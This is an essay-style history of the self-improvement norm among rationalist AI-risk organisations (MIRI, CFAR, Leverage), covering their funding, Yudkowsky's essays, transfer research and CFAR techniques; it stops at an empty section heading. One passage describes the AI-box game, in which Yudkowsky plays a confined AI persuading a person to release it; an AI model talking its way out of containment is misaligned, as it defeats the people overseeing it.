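# Psychological self-improvement as an expected part of existential-risk work in rationalist organisations

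## What was asked of researchers, and by which organisations

During the 2000s and 2010s, a small circle of people in the San Francisco Bay Area tried to prevent human extinction, and many of them came to believe that they had to improve their own minds to do it. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes this belief around two Berkeley organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Jessica Taylor, who wrote it, did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She wrote that people there thought it important to work on their own psychology until they could solve "extremely hard" problems whose answers would decide the entire future. Taylor added a clarification from Anna Salamon, who headed CFAR, that people who did not change themselves were usually accepted. Both statements can be true, so they leave open how hard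 each organisation pressed the belief on its people.

The extinction they had in mind would come mostly from advanced AI. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. In 2008 hardly anyone worked on the risk from AI. Salamon, who joined that year, estimated in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that the whole effort then came to about five full-time jobs, spread across perhaps twenty people. She remembered working very hard and feeling cut off from nearly everyone else, people "who we had to save without them getting it".

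Many of those who joined them came from the rationalist community, which formed around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. Its founding text is the Sequences, a series of essays on how to think better that Yudkowsky published between 2006 and 2009. Some readers took the essays as a guide to living as well as to arguing. Taylor was drawn to MIRI partly because people there based how they talked to each other and what they did with their lives on the Sequences. Effective altruism, a movement that uses research and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, overlapped heavily with the rationalist community and supplied money and recruits to CFAR and a third organisation, Leverage Research.

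### Three organisations

MIRI is the oldest of the three. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and by the 2010s its staff were doing mathematical research on how to make a very capable AI safe. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explained that MIRI hoped to clear up confusions about ideas such as "alignment", roughly the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want, so that later developers could see the problem plainly. MIRI did not expect solutions to its research problems to tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. Yudkowsky compared the situation to a world trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Research like this depends mostly on the researcher's own thinking and needs very little equipment, which partly explains why researchers' minds became a subject of attention. It also required people who would work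 for less. Taylor had an offer from Google when she chose MIRI, and knew that she was taking a pay cut.

CFAR grew out of MIRI, where Salamon had worked since 2008. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, she volunteered in 2011 to address a problem Yudkowsky kept running into, which was that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In her own later account, which differs slightly, she credits Yudkowsky with the suggestion and says she wanted to provide a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less alienated. The organisation existed on paper from July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name in 2012. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* gives 2012 as the founding year and credits Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as founders.

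CFAR's main work was a residential workshop of four and a half days, at which some 25 to 35 participants learned thinking techniques and tried them on problems in their own lives. It cost $3,900 at one time. Salamon estimates that about 1,900 people attended a programme of that length or longer. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, had given CFAR over $3.5 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it over $1.6 million. Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. After 2020, CFAR spent about five years in what *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) calls hibernation, and then ran two pilot workshops.

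Geoff Anders, a philosopher trained at Rutgers University, founded Leverage Research in 2011. Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* reports that he told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that progress on the world's most stubborn problems was held up by a lack of insight into human behaviour, not a lack of money, ambition or technology. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave hundreds of thousands more.

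Existential risk was one of several concerns at Leverage, which was never an AI safety organisation in the way MIRI was. Most of its staff ruled out AI research early on because they had concluded that nobody could pursue it safely. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2019), writing as its spokesperson, named global poverty, totalitarianism and the threat of nuclear war as the problems its first members had in mind. Leverage belongs in this history because its members meant to change the course of the world and because, as Laurenson found, self-improvement was the one thing nearly all of them worked on together.

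Its size is hard to estimate. Hesketh-Rowe thought the early Leverage was better described as a research community than a research organisation, since a salary was only one way of taking part. The nonprofit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Leverage Research*, show spending of about $655,000 in 2014, the highest of any year on file, and $392,000 in 2018. Its four paid officers each received between $11,500 and $16,000 in 2014. The whole enterprise was larger, because these figures exclude Paradigm Academy, a for-profit sister company that trained individuals and helped start-ups. The original group broke up in 2019, and a smaller institute under Anders kept the name.

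People and programmes moved between the three organisations. Timelines Wiki records that CFAR ran a summer fellowship for MIRI in 2015 and a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017, and that the two organisations jointly taught computer scientists about AI risk from February 2018. Nevin Freeman, Leverage's fifth employee, found LessWrong through an article on an environmental website and held a visiting fellowship at MIRI. He later gave part of his salary to Anders before going to work for him. Tallinn heard Anders's pitch during the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

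It is often unclear who belonged to these organisations. Taylor thought Leverage had a fairly clear boundary and CFAR did not, because CFAR invited different people to different events and many important conversations included people who worked elsewhere. Hesketh-Rowe's description suggests that even Leverage's boundary was less clear than that. Someone at the margin of such a group has no job to lose by refusing to take part in its practices, but could well lose friends or a place to live.

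### The self-improvement norm

The self-improvement norm is the shared belief that people working on existential risk should keep improving their own minds so that they can solve the problem. People practised it mostly through conversation. In debugging, a term borrowed from programmers, one person helps another find and change an unwanted habit, belief or feeling. Leverage also used charting, Anders's technique of drawing a person's beliefs, goals and actions on paper as linked boxes so that someone can try to change them.

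Expecting people to change themselves for their work is not strange in itself. Professional training does this too, but an employer who sends an engineer on a course wants a particular skill and can tell when the engineer has it. Under this norm, researchers were expected to work on their fears, motives and attachments, and nobody could say when a researcher's mind would be good enough, since nobody had yet solved the problem it was needed for.

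Therapy examines a person's mind just as deeply, but patients usually seek it because of their own distress, and they can stop when they feel better or have had enough. Therapists also keep the treatment separate from the rest of the patient's life. Taylor pointed to the profession's norm that people get therapy only from strangers, which colleagues and housemates who debug one another cannot follow.

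Ordinary self-help is the closest comparison for what Leverage's researchers did. In *Crying Through the Walls*, David Morris argued that Leverage was in substance more a self-help group than a research organisation, and he was partly right. Freeman told Laurenson that he used charting on the unease he felt when walking past strangers in the street, traced it to beliefs about who counts as creepy, and felt noticeably calmer afterwards, which is the kind of result readers of self-help books hope for. But Morris's description leaves out why Freeman's colleagues regarded such hours as work. According to Laurenson, most of them hoped to overcome whatever was holding them back from changing the world.

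The norm is therefore distinctive because of the reason given for it, that other people's fate depends on the change. A shy person whose shyness affects no one else may decide to stay shy. If humanity's survival might depend on overcoming that shyness, staying shy begins to look selfish, and no amount of effort is obviously enough. CFAR's recent history shows that an organisation can teach the techniques without giving this reason. Salamon wrote in 2025 that CFAR was no longer asking anyone to sacrifice parts of their well-being, or to adopt its habits, on the grounds that this would somehow help with AI risk. About two thirds of what its workshops teach is unchanged.

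### Four strengths, and one test

People can believe in the norm of psychological self-improvement without holding anyone else to it. How a group treats people who decline shows how strongly it applies the norm.

- Offered: nothing happens. The person goes without, and nobody brings it up again.
- Encouraged: the person keeps the job and the good opinion of colleagues, but people go on making the case, and those who take part get more company and attention.
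- Expected: no rule compels the person, but refusal counts against them, whether in a supervisor's judgement or in how far others trust them.
- Required: the person loses the post, or never gets it.

The test concerns the consequences of refusing, because official wording can overstate or understate what was required. An anonymous writer stated in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) that Leverage expected members on its payroll to undergo charting or debugging with a "trainer" who also evaluated their job performance. If that is right, turning down a session meant turning down one's own assessor, so it hardly matters whether a written rule made sessions compulsory. In 2016, Leverage's recruiters gave every candidate a warning from an internal handbook that everyone who joined should anticipate "serious emotional challenges" from the process of self-improvement. This is close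 to a condition of entry, but it leaves open what would happen to a recruit who later refused.

Leverage could also accept a refusal. One former employee told Laurenson that they were ill for days after a session of bodywork, a hands-on practice that a visiting lecturer taught there. The employee decided not to do any more bodywork but kept helping the lecturer with practical arrangements. For that person, at least, bodywork was optional, whereas Leverage apparently expected charting with a trainer. A single grade for a whole organisation can hide such differences between practices.

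Taken at face value, Salamon's remark about acceptance means that the norm at MIRI and CFAR was usually only encouraged. But the head of an organisation may not be the best judge of how refusing would affect a junior colleague, and the test works only where somebody has refused, of which few cases are known. Many who joined wanted the self-improvement as much as the job, so it is hard to tell from outside whether anyone was free to refuse. Taylor, though critical, thinks most of the techniques were not bad, and some of her most important friendships at the time grew largely out of a shared interest in them.

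### What the evidence can show

Founding essays such as the Sequences are good evidence of why people held the norm, but they provide no evidence of what happened in an office ten years later.

Organisations' own documents are more useful for dates, money and stated aims, though their writers usually wanted something from readers. Salamon's 2025 post is a fundraising appeal. Hesketh-Rowe was trying to repair Leverage's relations with effective altruists, and had joined the staff only after the events she summarised. Admissions in such documents deserve more weight than boasts. Salamon, for example, wrote that many at CFAR had worked sixty hours a week or more, and had endured and sometimes caused great hardship, which was not an obvious way to attract donations.

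Signed testimony is the most informative evidence of what living under the norm was like, and also the most disputed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Taylor's post with a different explanation of the mental breakdowns she had described. Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), records that LessWrong readers' votes then took her post from above 200 points to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. The votes measure how persuasive readers found each account, not how accurate it was. Leverage also had signed defenders. Joe Corabi, a philosophy professor, wrote in to add context after a critical post. He has known Anders since graduate school and volunteered at Leverage on and off from its founding, and ProPublica lists him as an unpaid board member from 2020 to 2023. Nearly everyone who saw these organisations from the inside has either a similar tie or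 a grievance.

Pseudonymous testimony lets people speak who would otherwise keep quiet, but nobody can ask them how they know. *Common knowledge* was written by someone who had made friends with several Leverage members between 2016 and 2018 and reported no personal harm. The writer substantially rewrote one passage and referred readers to a reply from Hesketh-Rowe. Another LessWrong user vouched for the writer's good standing. The post uses "high-demand group", meaning a group that claims an unusually large share of its members' time, loyalty and inner life, rather than "cult", which people loosely apply to all kinds of subcultures.

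Journalists can ask one person to respond to another's account. Laurenson had professional fact-checkers review her article, interviewed Anders on the record, and printed denials beside accusations. She also disclosed that one of her main sources is a close friend and that she had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds CFAR.

The remaining sources are a few surveys, the best known of which is CFAR's own longitudinal study of workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015. It can show whether participants thought their lives had improved since they attended. But participants went home after four or five days, and an employee who had been expected to work on themselves for years might have answered quite differently.

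## 2001–2011: The argument that a very hard problem needs a better mind

At first, in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky looked for colleagues whose minds were already good enough, rather than asking people to improve their minds. He wrote a web page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, to find them. A seed AI is a program that can improve its own design until it far surpasses its makers. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist, quoted the page in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). He at first thought it was someone's attempt to parody Yudkowsky, and he dates it to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24.

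Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", who would need programming ability, experience and reliable output, and that competition for these places would be very tight. He was tempted to count a doctorate in AI against a candidate. He wrote that the people he eventually hired would have such a sharp sense of the ethics involved that they would not need to read the whole page, and admitted that he had written much of it to scare everyone else away. When Kaufman asked him in 2017 whether he would retract it, he preferred to compare himself to a scientist looking back at an old paper.

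The page did scare people away. Several said so in comments under Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), an invitation to work with the Singularity Institute. They had concluded that the institute had little use for anyone except geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing only the programmers who would build the final system, and that Salamon could cooperate with many more kinds of people than he could.

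### Essays on becoming stronger

From 2007 Yudkowsky addressed anyone who was willing to improve. In *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)*, published that March, he contrasted the Japanese phrase in the title with the list of sins that Orthodox Jews recite on Yom Kippur. The list does not end with a promise to do better next year. He thought that people who study human bias often confess their biases without making such a promise either, and he wanted to hear how they planned to become less biased.

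In October 2008, Yudkowsky argued in *On Doing the Impossible* that people who call a problem impossible usually mean only that they can't see how to solve it, and that a few years of work may change this. He used his own experience as an example. In 1998 he told a prospective funder that building a seed AI would take thirty years and a project the size of the Manhattan Project. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could start on the groundwork, and the Singularity Institute began that way. He came to consider the plan entirely wrong but was glad he had stuck with the problem. He asked readers to persevere, first by not running away in the first few seconds, then by working for hours, and then by continuing for years.

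He also told most people not to try. He thought talent only qualified someone to make the attempt, which meant risking years of their life, and he did not want any reader to "needlessly plunge headlong into a life of permanent difficulty".

The next day's essay, *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, distinguishes desperate effort from extraordinary effort. Someone making a desperate effort tries as hard as if their life were at stake, which may help them lift a heavier weight than usual, but not a truck. To lift the truck, they must make an extraordinary effort, which means doing something that nobody taught them and that others may not understand. Yudkowsky ranked extraordinary effort higher but also thought it more dangerous, because a creative idea that goes wrong can hurt bystanders.

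In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky asked readers to set out to win while keeping in mind every reason to expect failure. His example was the AI-box experiment, a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person to let it out. The other player only had to keep refusing. Yudkowsky won the first three games and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He wrote that losing wrecked him for that day and the next. He reserved this level of effort for very special occasions and advised readers to reduce the strain on themselves if they could. One reader replied that the tension he described made their brain seize up and panic, and asked how to calm down enough to think.

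Yudkowsky turned from effort to training in *A Sense That More Is Possible*, published in March 2009. He asked why the world has schools of martial arts but no schools of rationality, by which he meant forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's values. Even the best thinkers he knew had taught themselves piecemeal, as he had, with less systematic practice than a first-dan black belt gets in fighting. He had worked out one skill, clearing up confused ideas, and had no room in his life to build another from scratch. He wanted people to pool their skills, train as hard as chess grandmasters and find out which methods worked, and he imagined successful practitioners with a visible "aura of awesome". Later critics charged that the Sequences promise too much, and they could cite passages like this one. CFAR was an attempt to build such a school, and years later someone from its past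 still recalled "the sense that more is possible" in *Creating a truly formidable Art*.

Salamon's *Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic* (2010) is much more practical. Another LessWrong user had wondered why intelligent people pursue their goals so badly, citing an aspiring comedian who studies by watching reruns of an old television cartoon. Salamon thought such failure needs no special explanation. An eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong, and most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective too. She listed things people don't do automatically, such as asking what they are trying to achieve, deciding how they would recognise progress, and trying several methods while tracking the results. She thought understanding the list would not be enough, because abstract knowledge has little effect on the impulses that drive behaviour. Someone who knows that a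 glass floor is safe may still be afraid to step on it, and has to walk across it many times before the fear fades.

### The argument assembled

None of these essays sets out the whole case for the self-improvement norm. Read together, they support an argument in five steps:

1. The future depends on solving one problem, which is how to build a very capable AI that is safe.
2. Ordinary competence will not solve it.
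3. What researchers lack is partly a matter of habits of thought and motivation.
4. People can train these.
5. So those who work on the problem ought to train them.

Salamon said nearly all of this in a comment under her 2009 call. An eighteen-year-old who had left high school asked which skills would make a person useful to the institute, and Salamon first advised working on rationality. She wrote that to help with existential risk "at all", people need an unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly despite strong emotions. They also need the ability to take conclusions about remote and abstract matters seriously enough to feel and act on them. She warned that the second ability is dangerous without the first, because someone who thinks as badly as 95% of the population may do harm by acting on such conclusions.

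The call was for people who were capable, passionate about reducing existential risk, and "seriously" aspiring to rationality, with mathematical brilliance as a bonus. Wanting to improve was therefore a condition of entry.

### One problem, and how hard it is

Yudkowsky thought the future depended on a single problem because the creation of the first AI able to improve itself might determine the outcome for everyone. That AI's goals would then matter more than almost anything people did. The institute's recruiters took the same view in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), where they called shaping this event "the world's most important task".

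Many people told Yudkowsky that such work was futile, because powerful corporations or armed forces would build the first AIs for their own ends. He answered in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that if he believed this he would be looking for a way to change it, and that he tended to picture a small, privately funded team instead. Corporations did go on to build the most capable systems. That does not make research on safe AI futile, but the outcome also depends on executives, officials and engineers whom a theorist in Berkeley may never influence, so some of the problems call for quite different abilities. The institute needed ordinary competence even in 2009, when Salamon's list of useful traits included web design, a legal background, experience of running large events and the ability to get mundane things done reliably.

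The claim that ordinary competence falls short is more plausible for theoretical work, where nobody had a curriculum to offer and few trained scientists had tried. A commenter under *On Doing the Impossible* disagreed even there. The commenter wrote that philosophers began working on "impossible" problems thousands of years ago, and that science began when some of them gave up and chose problems they had some chance of solving, which eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones. The objection is serious because the commenter accepted that the problem is hard and disputed only that hard problems need a special sort of person.

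Yudkowsky could reply that a deadline rules out such a slow route, but his own history partly supports the commenter. By his account, AI came to look less impossible because he spent years learning about it, though he thought such progress also took enough natural ability and the drive not to give up. His AI-box victories do not help his case much either. They show that people can be wrong about what is impossible, but he kept the conversations secret and told readers only that he "just did it the hard way", so nobody else could learn the skill from them.

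### Alexander's objection

Yudkowsky put the claim about motivation into a short story, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *On Really Trying*. A teacher in an imagined future asks his class how Einstein, Schrödinger and von Neumann all missed something important about quantum physics. One pupil blames a "lack of pragmatic motivation". He explains that the builders of the atomic bomb urgently needed their answers, while confusion about quantum theory didn't immediately affect anyone's technology. The story is weak evidence, since an author can give a fictional pupil any explanation he likes. The pupil's explanation is also more about circumstances than motivation, since physicists with an urgent need would have had a system around them to remove their other burdens.

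The best-known objection came from Scott Alexander in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009). He accepted the value of ordinary good sense, but asked what the formal techniques taught on LessWrong add for an intelligent person who already knows some science. Another user had invited readers to list the benefits, but only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they listed were not very practical. Alexander also saw no sign that successful people in history had tended to study such techniques. He guessed that the correlation between this extra rationality and success in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would explain about one per cent of the variation in success (0.1 squared). The figure was only a guess, however, and a few volunteers' answers are weak evidence for either side.

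Alexander counted scientific discovery but not gains in philosophy or understanding, although he said he had gained a great deal of clarity himself. This is a fair way to count for most careers, but people trying to clear up confused ideas about AI may have needed clarity more than any other benefit.

He also suspected that akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best, holds people back more than bad reasoning does. A comment under *A Sense That More Is Possible* makes the same point: even a stupid person can think of fifty ways to improve his life, and most would work if he did them. If so, lessons in probability will not help much, and there is a stronger case for working on motives and fears. Salamon's essay recommended such work the following year, and people in these organisations later did it when they debugged one another.

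Trying harder does not obviously cure akrasia. In a long exchange in the comments on *On Doing the Impossible*, one reader described trying solutions that worked for everybody else and seeing them fail for no visible reason, so laziness and stupidity always seemed the most likely explanation. After several rounds of extra effort, the reader decided to stop fighting these supposed faults and work around them.

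Yudkowsky had in effect already answered Alexander in 2008, when he wrote that it takes a tremendous amount of rationality before a person stops making stupid mistakes. He thought existing rationalists had received too little training to show what training could do. This may be true, but it can excuse any disappointing result, because people who do no better can always be told that they need more training. It is testable only if someone says how much is enough. Patri Friedman, an activist and software engineer, accepted the disappointing results and blamed the method. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), he argued that reading and debating on a forum feels like self-improvement but takes time away from the practice that would produce it.

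### Does better thinking carry over?

The argument works only if practising on everyday problems later helps people with AI. Psychologists call this transfer, and have looked for it since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that their estimates improved much less for other shapes.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The participants had already read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending it along several roads at once. The same idea solves the medical problem, since several weak rays can meet at the tumour from different directions. Many people had the knowledge they needed but did not notice that it applied until the experimenters told them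 the story would help.

Training in statistics has had more encouraging results. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) briefly taught people why large samples are more reliable than small ones. Those people then reasoned better about everyday questions, including kinds the training had not covered. Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, found that after two weeks the benefit on unfamiliar kinds of question had shrunk but not disappeared. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) gave business students one session of training against common biases and observed how they handled a case in their ordinary coursework. Students who had already had the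 training were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis.

Attempts to raise general ability have done worse. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed research on chess, music and working-memory training, and found that benefits outside the trained activity almost vanished in the better-designed studies.

So people can quickly learn a specific rule and apply it in new situations, at least for a while. That supports teaching such rules to people who work on AI, but it gives little reason to expect the training to improve their thinking in general. None of these experiments measured whether a trained person is more likely to find a new idea after years on an unsolved problem, which is what mattered to the Singularity Institute.

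### Schools that cannot test their teaching

Yudkowsky knew the evidence was weak. In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, he wrote that telling successful training from unsuccessful training was "the essential, blocking obstacle". He complained that the usual experiment had students practise for an hour and tested them two weeks later. He wanted someone to put half the applicants through one version of a three-month summer programme and half through another, then survey them all five years later.

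In the same month he published two warnings about schools that teach without such tests. He took the title of *Epistemic Viciousness* from an essay by the philosopher Gillian Russell about bad habits of belief in the martial arts. Martial arts students revere their teachers and the founders of their art, and have to take a lot on trust because they cannot learn it from a book. A student who has practised a special move for twenty years has strong reasons not to find out that it is useless, and nobody can safely test a lethal technique on a classmate. Yudkowsky feared that a school of rationality would develop the same habits. *Rationality As Martial Art*, a short reference entry for the community by Yudkowsky, Grognor and colleagues, still leaves open whether rationality training has this problem.

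*3 Levels of Rationality Verification* was his attempt at a remedy. Some tests would only need to keep a school's reputation accurate, as when a martial-arts master has to fight the masters of other schools. Researchers comparing two teaching methods would need a more exact measurement that they could repeat on many students. An organisation awarding qualifications would need tests that students could not pass by cheating or by studying only for the test.

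His own circle had nothing of the kind. Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent part of the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects for the institute and learning from one another. Salamon wrote that working with them had transformed her world and that "it felt like I was learning to think". That feeling, however sincere, doesn't show that her thinking had improved, since Russell's martial artists could also feel they were learning to fight while practising a move that would fail them in a real fight.

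### Training once, training for ever, or choosing the able

Even if training helps, researchers have to decide how much of it to do, because an hour of training is an hour not spent on the problem itself. Suppose an hour of training raises the chance of a good future by *t*, an hour of research raises it by *w*, and that future has value *V*. Training is the better use of the hour when *tV* is greater than *wV*. *V* cancels out, so the size of the stakes is no reason to choose training over research. If the first few hours teach the most, as they probably do with simple rules, *t* soon falls below *w*, and the argument supports taking a course and then returning to research. Continual training makes sense only if it keeps producing large improvements, and nobody had shown that it does.

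The stakes do not cancel out when the sacrifice is the researcher's own well-being. Anyone who weighs an unhappy year against even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances will always choose the improvement, so the argument can require more of researchers than ordinary ambition does. But if training leaves a researcher exhausted, or more confident in a mistake, it lowers the chance of a good future, and that loss must also be multiplied by *V*.

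Yudkowsky's essays give some support to endless training. His example of *tsuyoku naritai* includes someone who has become the greatest Go player in history and still wants to improve. Yet in *On Doing the Impossible* he repeatedly adds that people will make progress only if their native ability is high enough, which is a reason to choose researchers carefully. Competition results offered some evidence of that ability. In 2009 Yudkowsky told a would-be applicant that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, would help to get his attention. A medal is an imperfect guide to a person's future research, but it is much harder to fake than a report of personal growth.

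He also praised Daniel Burfoot's suggestion that intelligence seemed to matter so much because everyone was improvising, with little training or systematic practice, which left intelligence as the most important factor. On this view, good training would eventually make selecting able people less important, but it did not yet exist in 2011, so looking for such people was safer.

Choosing people for their character is harder. When the institute's supporters discussed a recruiting plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, one commenter doubted that the most rational candidates would look altruistic, since they ought to be very uncertain about morality. If so, a recruiter might have to choose between rationality and altruism.

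## 2012–2019: CFAR's techniques, its turn to AI risk and its measured results

The school of rationality that Yudkowsky had imagined in 2009 began as a series of summer camps. Timelines Wiki lists a week-long "minicamp" in 2011 and three more in 2012. In spring 2012, CFAR offered LessWrong readers prizes for inventing exercises that taught a thinking skill. By 2014 it was running nine workshops a year and had held its first in Europe.

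The four-and-a-half-day workshops took about 25 guests at first, later about 32, and sometimes as many as 60. The fee of nearly $4,000 was a serious obstacle for guests, who were mostly in their twenties. A guest at the 2019 Prague workshop recalled in *CFAR Workshop in Hindsight* that they had hesitated for months because it cost far more than anything they had ever bought. CFAR reported 909 workshop alumni on its home page in July 2017, and Salamon later estimated the number at 1,900.

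Leah, an instructor at CFAR for a year, used to tell people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She remembered that some colleagues, unlike her, worked there because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk. Most participants could ignore this difference in motive, because CFAR offered them only self-improvement. They paid, practised on problems from their own lives and went home, and nobody penalised them if they never used a technique again.

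### From a list of bugs to a plan

Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop* (2018) that a key question to ask throughout life is whether you know what you are doing and why. He had written a handbook for the workshops in 2016, and the published version, *Participant handbook* (2021), covers at least thirteen techniques. According to CFAR's page for the *CFAR Handbook*, it grew out of worksheets and is meant to refresh past participants' memories. Seven of the exercises are enough to show how the teaching worked. Each is applied here to an imaginary participant, a mathematician who proved a theorem in March and still has no draft of the paper by June.

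The mathematician starts with a bugs list. Guests wrote down anything in their lives that they wanted to work better, from a habit of losing keys to a quarrel with a parent. She writes "no draft since March". Guests drew on their lists in later classes, since people learn a technique more easily on a problem they actually have. The exercise is not based on psychological research.

Next she tries goal factoring, in which she treats even an unwanted habit as if she had chosen it for a reason. She writes down "putting off the paper" and lists what she gains from it. While there is no draft, nobody can find a mistake in the proof, and a senior colleague whose method she has improved on has no cause to be annoyed. Her mornings also stay free for new mathematics, which she enjoys more than writing. She then checks the list by imagining she had all these benefits and a finished paper too. If she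 still feels reluctant, she has missed something and keeps looking. If not, she looks for ways to get the same benefits without putting off the paper. She could ask a friend to check the doubtful step, tell the colleague about the result over lunch, and write for only one hour a day.

Goal factoring resembles a method from decision analysis in which people list their aims before comparing their options. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney found that people facing a decision left out nearly half of the aims they later recognised as important. This is a good reason to list aims carefully, but it doesn't show that doing so will stop people from procrastinating.

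The inner simulator is CFAR's name for a person's intuitive expectations, such as the sense of where a thrown ball will land. To consult it, the mathematician imagines reaching the end of July without a draft. If this doesn't surprise her, she doesn't expect her plan to work. She asks herself what went wrong, and easily imagines that she read her email first and it took up the hour. She keeps changing the plan and imagining the failure again until it would surprise her.

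The exercise resembles the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain. More explanations may help a planner, though they can all be wrong.

The last step is a trigger-action plan, which ties one small action to a definite cue. Hers is "When I put my coffee down on my desk, I open the draft." She will notice the cue, and the action takes a few seconds, whereas "Work on the paper in the mornings" is too vague. She rehearses the plan in her head several times, picturing the cup and the desk.

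This technique has the best evidence of the seven. CFAR adapted it from implementation intentions, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer began studying in the 1990s. In an early experiment, he and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in within two days of the holiday. About three quarters of those who had decided when and where to write it did so on time, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of the method and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that an average person who made such a plan would do better than about three quarters of those who made none.

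But many of the goals in that research were short and definite, and the method does not help everyone equally. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's main study of its own participants, cites a finding that the method was less helpful to perfectionists who felt that others expected extremely high standards of them. Researchers who believe that humanity's survival depends on their work might well feel like that.

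### Working on feelings and disagreements

If the mathematician puts her coffee down, opens the draft and closes it again, the plan about coffee has not addressed what is stopping her. She might then try Focusing, which Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist at the University of Chicago, developed from studies of recorded therapy sessions. He thought patients who improved tended to pause and search for words for a vague feeling in the body. The mathematician sits quietly, thinks about the paper and notices a tightness in her throat. Nothing changes when she tries the word "bored", but the tightness eases a little when she tries "exposed". She asks what about the paper makes her feel exposed, waits for an answer instead of working one out, and finds she is afraid the theorem will look trivial once she writes it down.

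Researchers also applied Focusing to the research itself. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) reports that Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, used it when she was stuck. She would ask herself why she thought something was possible at all, and often got unstuck by following the intuitions that came up.

The evidence for Gendlin's idea is mostly correlational. Antonio Pascual-Leone and Nikita Yeryomenko (2017) combined ten studies of therapy and found that patients who attended more closely to their inner experience did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.2. People who are already recovering may find this easier. Focusing also has a weakness as a guide to the truth, because the mathematician's sense of relief is evidence only that she has described her fear correctly, not that her theorem is or isn't trivial.

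Internal double crux treats a person's inner conflict as a disagreement between two people. One side of the mathematician wants to finish the paper this month, and the other wants to keep checking. She names each side and writes a dialogue between them, one line at a time. Before answering, each side has to admit whatever is true in the other's last line. She stops when both sides can accept a plan, such as having a friend check the proof for a week and then writing regardless.

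The exercise has much in common with Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which patients talk to different "parts" of themselves. One MIRI researcher first encountered the therapy at a CFAR workshop in 2012. In a small trial by Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013), 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either this therapy or information about their disease, and those who had the therapy reported less pain and better physical function afterwards. The trial did not test CFAR's version, and its results may not apply to mathematicians with writer's block.

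Double crux, which CFAR developed for its own classes, is a technique for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change a person's mind about the main question if it changed. Suppose a colleague tells the mathematician to forget the paper and prove the next theorem. They first check that they disagree about the same thing, and then each looks for a crux. The colleague would change his mind if he thought other people would build on the paper, and the mathematician would change hers if she thought nobody would. They now share a question they can investigate, so they write to three likely readers. The technique works less well when a belief rests on many small reasons, none of which would change the person's mind alone. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of double crux, but Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought it had helped his researchers work together.

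The evidence is weaker for the techniques that aim at deeper psychological change. Dozens of trials support trigger-action plans, which change specific behaviours, such as when someone opens a file. Focusing and internal double crux are supposed to change what a person fears and wants, which is often what people hoped to do under the self-improvement norm. Nobody had tested either technique on people trying to solve research problems.

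### Testing the classes

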